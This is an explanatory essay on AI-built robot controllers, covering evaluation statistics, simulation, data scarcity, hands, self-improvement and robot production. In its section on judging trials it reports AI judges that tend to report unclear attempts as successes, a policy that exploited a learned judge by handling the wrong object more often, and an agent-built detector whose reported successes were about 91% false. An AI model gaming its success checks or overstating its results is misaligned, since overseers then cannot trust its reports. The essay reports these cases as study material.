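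Comparing two versions of a controller can take even more trials than the final check. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each version, or almost 24 hours on one robot. A test that stops as soon as the result is clear can save up to a third of the trials. With only 10 trials, a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026). An agent that keeps whichever version scored best in 10 trials will therefore often keep one that scored higher by chance. *PhAIL* (2026) found that 10 to 20 trials per condition were typical in 13 recent papers on VLAs, none of which reported confidence intervals.

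Simulation can replace only some of these trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term averages the results $f_j$ of $N$ simulated trials. The second term corrects this average by the typical difference between $n$ real results $Y_i$ and simulated trials of the same situations. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that this saves up to a quarter of the real trials when real and simulated results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

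### Judging each trial

Someone also has to judge whether each of the 300 trials succeeded. If an AI could do this from video, the test could run overnight without anyone watching. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested AI judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached the 0.77 accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no judge scored above 0.60.

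The judges did well when they only had to identify which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in. When the video was unclear, they tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the relevant part improved the best judge's score by about two percentage points. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Judges trained for a particular setup can also be more accurate. Li and colleagues cite one that reached 95.2% accuracy on an arm in surroundings it had seen in training.

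A judge with an accuracy of 0.77 can't run the 300-trial test alone. If it mislabels 23% of successes, it will report about 69 failures by a controller that never fails. It will also miss some real failures. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, a run with no reported failures shows only that

$$p < \frac{3}{s\,n},$$

so a judge that catches half of the failures doubles the number of trials. Force sensors or a scale under the tote could give a firmer verdict, but somebody has to design such a check for each task.

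*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that the more easily and often a method can give verdicts, the less those verdicts reveal about the task. Wrong verdicts do the most harm when a policy trains on them, because training then favours any behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts. In one experiment described by Li and colleagues, training a policy against a learned judge raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also handled the wrong object 10.9 points more often. In another, an agent built its own success detector from 16 attempts. The detector later reported 699 successes, of which about 91% were false.

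A simulator tracks every object's exact position, but its success check can still be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes checks that count a task as done when an object merely passes through the right place, and others that reject a valid way of doing the task. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulated benchmarks, including a check that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. After the corrections, one method's score on a set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. An AI that builds its own simulator would have to catch such errors itself, or spend days training towards the wrong goal.

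### Three estimates

The measured times allow rough estimates for three jobs. The estimates assume that the AI works without a break, that each trial takes two minutes including an automatic reset, that each trial can be judged reliably, and that the controller passes the 300-trial check on the first attempt.

The first job is a walking gait for a robot such as the Unitree G1, using an existing simulator and training recipe. Each round has 15 minutes of training, ten trials and 15 minutes of repairs. The second is a new task for an arm that already has a simulator model, though the objects are new. Each round has an hour of training, 20 trials and 20 minutes of repairs. The third is a new robot body with no simulator. Each round also has an hour of training and 20 trials, but repairs take 80 minutes because the fault could lie in the motors, the sensors or the simulated physics. The number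 of rounds for each job is a guess.

| Part of the job | Walking, known robot | New arm task | New body, no simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting and measuring the robot | 15 min | 30 min | 8 h |
| Building the simulator | – | 2 h | 24 h |
| Producing teacher data | – | 2 h | 4 h |
| Training, trials and repairs | 5 × 50 min | 6 × 2 h | 20 × 3 h |
| Final check | 10 h | 10 h | 10 h |
| Total with one robot | about 14 h | about 27 h | about 106 h |
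| Total with eight robots | about 4 h | about 14 h | about 86 h |

Premise 6's "hours or days" is realistic for the first two jobs under these assumptions. Most of that time is spent running the robot. Even if the AI and the training took no time, one robot would need nearly 12 hours for the walking job and 14 for the arm task. Adding seven robots would therefore save more time than using a much faster AI.

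Two failed final checks, each ending halfway and followed by another round of repairs, would add 14 hours to the arm estimate. If a person has to reset the scene, the arm's 14 hours of trials would take nearly two working days instead of running through the night. A task with delicate contact could need many more than six rounds, or the controller might never reach a 1% failure rate.

The third estimate is much less certain, because nobody has timed an agent doing the whole job. It allows a day for building a simulator, which Hu and colleagues say can take people months to tune. It also assumes that nothing breaks. There may be only one prototype of a new robot, so a cracked gearbox could stop the work for a week while a replacement arrives, however fast the AI is. Four or five days is therefore close to a best case, and several weeks seems more likely. A sturdy four-legged robot could learn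 a first gait sooner by training directly on hardware, as in *DayDreamer*, but a tall humanoid would need a harness to survive its early falls.

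## From single controllers to generally capable robots

A controller that puts plates in a tote can't handle a wet cloth or a stuck drawer. Premise 7 is that many such controllers add up to general physical competence. If that is true, an AI that can build a controller for a new arm task in about a day could build controllers for most manual jobs, one task at a time.

People who expect very capable AI still disagree about how soon AI systems could keep their own mines, chip factories and power plants running without any human help. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance within twenty years below 10%, and his median is fifty years.

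That milestone is far more demanding than a useful household robot, but the disagreement is about the same issues. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots do little useful work today mainly because their control is poor. Timothy Lee gives more weight to weak hands, short working lives and the cost of repairs. Building controllers quickly would remove the main obstacle if Cotra is right, but would leave several obstacles in place if Lee is right.

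### Many builders and many copies

Copies of an AI engineer can work in parallel. At the earlier estimate of 27 hours per task, one robot arm would need about three years to work through a thousand tasks. A hundred arms, each with its own AI engineer, would need 11 days. About half of the 27 hours is spent on trials with a real arm, so more copies of the AI don't help much without more arms.

In *ENPIRE*'s experiments, larger teams reached good solutions sooner, but according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), each robot was used less as more were added. The robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model. A faster model would reduce this idle time.

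Inference Magazine argues that automated research will speed up robotics less than it speeds up AI, because robots need real-world trials, while researchers can test a better AI training method entirely on a computer. Simulators reduce the need for these trials, since SimEX's agents did most of their practice in simulation. The remaining real-world trials still set a minimum time for each task, but they don't limit how many tasks can proceed at once.

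Once one arm has learned a task, every arm of the same build can run the same controller, and all of them can contribute experience. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that learn from their own work. In one project it describes, 16 robots practised eight tasks for four hours and shared what they learned. Success at restocking a freezer rose from 92% to 97%. But identical robots become different over time, and wear or a change in calibration can make a stored grasp setting wrong even though nobody has edited the software.

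A large collection of skills also has to work in sequence. Figure's dishwasher demonstration took 61 actions. Suppose each action fails with probability $p$, the robot notices a share $s$ of its failures, and it can retry each of those once with the same odds. The chance of finishing $n$ actions is

$$\left(1 - p\,(1 - s + s\,p)\right)^n .$$

With a 1% failure rate and no retries, the robot would finish all 61 actions only 54% of the time. If it noticed and retried every failure, it would finish 99% of the time. If it noticed only three quarters of them, it would finish 85% of the time. General competence therefore depends heavily on detecting failures, which automatic judges still do poorly when success depends on contact. Retries also can't fix failures that do permanent damage, such as breaking a plate.

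### Carrying skills over to new tasks and bodies

Even with a thousand controllers, each built for one task, a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen will soon face a task that none of them covers. It then needs to use skills from earlier tasks on the new one.

Few experiments test this. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, count two jobs as different tasks only if they need different skills or the same skills in a different order. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but taking one from inside a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot has to open the door first. They applied this definition to the tests of seven systems. In four, including Eureka and ENPIRE's pin experiment, the robot was trained and scored on the same task. For a fifth, the published details weren't enough to tell.

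The other two did test new combinations of skills. ASPIRE, for example, built its library of lessons on short simulated tasks, then used it without further learning on longer tasks that combine several steps. ASPIRE also tried skills discovered in simulation on a robot with a different body.

Lessons and programs should transfer between robots more easily than policies. "Grasp the pot by its handle" is useful advice for almost any arm, whereas a network's weights depend on where a particular robot's motors and cameras are. For a fast policy, mostly the training method carries over. Seo and colleagues used one method to train walking policies for two different humanoids, but each robot needed its own training run.

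Scores on RoboDojo, the benchmark of two-armed tasks, show how unevenly current systems generalise. The following figures come from a leaderboard of 28 September 2026 that Han and colleagues reproduce:

| System | Generalisation, standard scenes | Generalisation, randomised scenes | Precision | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicalRSI 1.0 (agent with a VLA) | 31.6 | 11.0 | 38.1 | 31.4% |
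| Simate-beta (VLA) | 40.5 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (agent) | 35.3 | 31.4 | 12.7 | 22.5% |
| DM0.5 (VLA) | 23.5 | 8.1 | 24.8 | 19.3% |

The first three columns give progress out of 100. Astra kept 89% of its score when the scenes changed at random, while DM0.5 kept 34%. The order reversed on precision, where Astra came last of the four. Breadth seems to come mainly from the general model, and precision from training on robot data. PhysicalRSI 1.0, which combines an agent with a VLA, had the highest overall success rate, but it failed in more than two thirds of attempts and performed poorly in randomised scenes.

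Teaching one network a new skill can also damage its old ones, as happened when Hu and colleagues trained π0.5 further on a single instruction. Han and colleagues cite one study in which a policy learned a large set of simulated kitchen tasks in groups, one after another, and forgot earlier ones. They cite another in which VLAs with broad earlier training resisted forgetting when they kept practising on old examples, and skills that had deteriorated came back. Separate networks avoid the problem, but the robot then has to choose among them. In a library of programs, a new skill may also conflict with an old one or make the right one harder to find.

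### The shortage of robot data

The most obvious way to give a robot broad skills is to train one large policy on a huge variety of examples, as developers did with language. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that the largest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, and that no comparable amount of robot data is publicly available.

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, expresses the shortage in time. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar answer. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which at 240 words a minute would take

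$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{240 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 119{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, he writes, a robot dataset of the same size would take 100,000 years to collect.

The rate could rise, since 100,000 robots recording around the clock would produce that much in one year. But a robot that repeats one job adds little variety, and teleoperation needs an operator for every robot. According to Potter, operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and only part of what they record is useful.

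Video is more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of footage, but considers it extremely hard to recover precise finger movements from flat images. Figure improved its robots' performance in unfamiliar homes by using recordings of people's everyday activity. This weakens the objection somewhat, although Figure also used robot demonstrations for each task.

Goldberg agrees that simulated data work well for flying and walking, but he considers them unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. His view now looks too pessimistic for some tasks, given how well policies trained on PyRUA-DataFarm's simulated examples worked on real robots. But those simulations started from recordings of the real robot, so the result doesn't show that a simulator can prepare a robot for objects and contacts that nobody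 has measured.

Robots can also collect better data. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* describes a policy that learns to predict how many steps remain in a task. These predictions serve as a reward and a test of success, so a fleet of robots can practise new tasks with little supervision. Choosing what to practise also helps. In one experiment that Han and colleagues cite, a system used a world model to direct skill learning and received 150 extra human demonstrations over three rounds. Average success on three tasks rose from 13% to 75%, but reached only 30% when the demonstrations were spread evenly.

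Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general. Engineers would combine learned networks with conventional methods, including MPC, to make a robot reliable at one job, and the data it recorded would then help it learn related jobs. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. Still, those figures show that useful robots can gather data much faster than research projects did.

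The shortage matters less for distillation than for training one general policy. A planner or an RL teacher in simulation produces its own examples, so an AI could build thousands of narrow controllers without 100,000 years of recordings. The AI would still need a good enough simulator for each task, and the robot would have less general experience to draw on when something unexpected happened.

### Hands and touch

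More data won't help if the recordings leave out information the robot needs. Rodney Brooks makes this case against training humanoids on video in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He has built robots for decades and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He calls the belief that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

According to Brooks, speech recognition systems learned from recordings that engineers had already processed using methods developed for telephone networks, and those methods kept the parts of the sound that listeners need. Videos of hands don't record the forces on the fingers, and teleoperation captures little more. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who lists its limits: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of the fingers beyond opening and closing, no sense of touch, and a precision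 of perhaps 1 to 3 cm.

Robot hands are also limited. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work, so most robots still use two parallel jaws or suction cups. Inference Magazine notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two recent robot hands have 17 and 94 sensors. An average man can lift at least 20 kg in each hand, compared with 9 kg for NASA's Robonaut 2 hand and 4 kg for the Shadow hand.

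Teleoperation also provides a reply to Brooks. A reader of Inference Magazine recalled a video, probably at least ten years old, of a remotely operated robot folding sheets and clearing a table. The operator had only the robot's clumsy hands and camera views to work with. If a person can do a task under those conditions, the hardware is good enough for it and the missing part is a controller. This reply doesn't cover tasks that the operator can't do either. Holson's proposed challenges would help to identify those tasks. They include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and having the robot clean peanut butter off its own hand.

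Robots may also manage without a human sense of touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the *Asterisk* debate, reports the argument that other sensors could compensate, as lidar and radar do for a driverless car's cameras. Timothy Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps if people fitted machines with bigger knobs. Figure's towel folding and bed making don't settle whether robots need touch, because Holson names folding towels and T-shirts as work that needs little wrist force or finger sensing.

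Better hands would require hardware research, which AI can speed up only partly. Inference Magazine describes projects funded by the British research agency ARIA to develop pressure-sensitive skin and artificial muscles. An AI could suggest materials and sensor layouts, but simulating a hand is a poor substitute for a month of hard use. A very capable AI would need fewer prototypes, but people would still have to build and test some.

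### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of what skilled workers know is missing from both videos and manuals. Timothy Lee thinks it might take decades to restart the world's chip factories if every employee disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained. His reason is that thousands of people know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from producing a particular fault.

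Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, since chip production already limits the growth of AI. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn it by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. This second reply is more convincing for handling plates than for making chips, since a failed experiment in a chip factory can cost far more than a broken plate.

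Cameras worn by workers could capture some of this knowledge and also let AI guide their work. Forethought expects an "industrial explosion" to begin this way, with AI advising workers in real time and coordinating large projects. It estimates that better-performing workers might double physical output, better-run organisations might triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work might double it again. Together, these changes could increase output roughly tenfold without any new robots.

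Timothy Lee agrees that AI could direct people in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything themselves, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra suggests that an AI population might eventually need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks tens of millions is more likely, because mines, forests and cable ducts are spread across the world. AI could therefore have large physical effects before premise 7 holds, as long as people cooperate.

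### Whether the gains compound

The path would be shorter still if each improvement made the next one easier. Han and colleagues separate what a robot can do, $x$, from the procedure that improves it, $\phi$. With experience $D$, they write one round as

$$x_{t+1} = U_{\phi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = R(\phi_t, x_t, D_t).$$

The first equation is ordinary learning, in which the procedure $\phi$ improves the robot. The second allows the system to revise the procedure itself. Their scale from L0 to L3 grades the evidence for each kind of change:

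| Level | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts during an attempt, then loses the change | It moves its gripper after missing a plate |
| L1 | The robot keeps an improvement that helps in later attempts | Retraining on missed grasps makes it drop fewer plates |
| L2 | The system revises how it learns and uses the revision in later learning | It starts collecting examples of slipping whenever it trains |
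| L3 | The revised way of learning produces larger gains in a fair comparison | Policies trained in the new way improve more than those trained in the old way |

For L3, the old procedure $\phi$ and the revised one $\phi'$ must start from the same robot policy $x_0$ with the same resources. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta G = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(J(U_{\phi'}(x_0)) - J(x_0)\big) - \big(J(U_{\phi}(x_0)) - J(x_0)\big)\right],$$

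where $J$ is the score on separate test tasks. Suppose both procedures start from a policy that succeeds 40% of the time and get ten hours on a robot. If the old one reaches 60% and the new one 70%, $\Delta G$ is 10 percentage points. Running the old procedure first and the new one afterwards, with scores of 40%, 60% and then 75%, would show only that the robot kept getting better.

Zhou and colleagues found no robot work that demonstrates recursive self-improvement in this strict sense. Their scale runs from L0 to L5, and its levels don't match those in the table. At L5, an independent evaluator has to confirm that each revised procedure improves the robot more than its predecessor did, across several tasks and with the same starting point and budget. A looser standard could mislead. For example, HARBOR's agents worked much faster when they had notes from earlier runs, but that comparison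 covered only one task.

The finding doesn't rule out compounding, since few researchers have tried to measure it. The experiment is also difficult, because both procedures need many physical trials and putting a robot back in its starting pose doesn't restore a worn object or cool a hot motor. Han and colleagues do cite one discouraging result, a simulated robotics project that didn't reach its goal even after long iteration and human repairs. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists several factors that might hold back a robot's next improvement, including missing experience, weak supervision and failure to retain what it has learned. A better learning procedure would help little if one of these were the limit.

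Premise 7 doesn't require compounding. Building controllers at a steady rate could still cover a wide range of work, and robots also benefit when general AI improves for other reasons. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on RoboDojo than GPT-5.5 without any robot improving its own learning procedure. The lack of evidence for compounding mainly weakens forecasts in which robot skill accelerates by itself.

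### Enough robots to run the controllers

A company can copy a finished controller almost instantly, but it has to manufacture every robot. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from Epoch AI, estimate current output:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
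| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Better controllers could therefore spread quickly among factory arms, but there are few humanoids to run them on. The fast growth in humanoids is a poor guide to future growth, because it started from very few machines and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

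New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Most components are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million reducers of the planetary type each year, and a humanoid needs about six, which caps production at roughly 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry uses any. If manufacturers adopted hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

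Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that people run the expansion, and they don't account for robots helping to build more robots.

Forethought includes that feedback. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests that machines could reproduce themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one year, although an appendix to the same research note gives "a few years". Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, or ten years at one year each. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, as Forethought calculates from the learning curve of the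 whole economy, it would take about five and a half years.

Timothy Lee estimates that it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to somewhere between 100 million and a billion robots. His estimate is longer than Forethought's, but they disagree more about when a prototype will be good enough for the expansion to begin. Lee expects durability to be a major obstacle. Factories making 3 million robots a year would sustain a fleet of 30 million if each robot lasted ten years, but only 3 million if each lasted one. A robot whose elbow motor wore out after a week would be uneconomical however well it was controlled.

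He therefore expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, while people carry parts, make repairs and handle the rest. He would shorten his forecast if cheap, easily repaired humanoids started spreading quickly. Cotra would lengthen hers if general-purpose robot control stopped improving, or if automation did not take over more of the work of producing chips and power.
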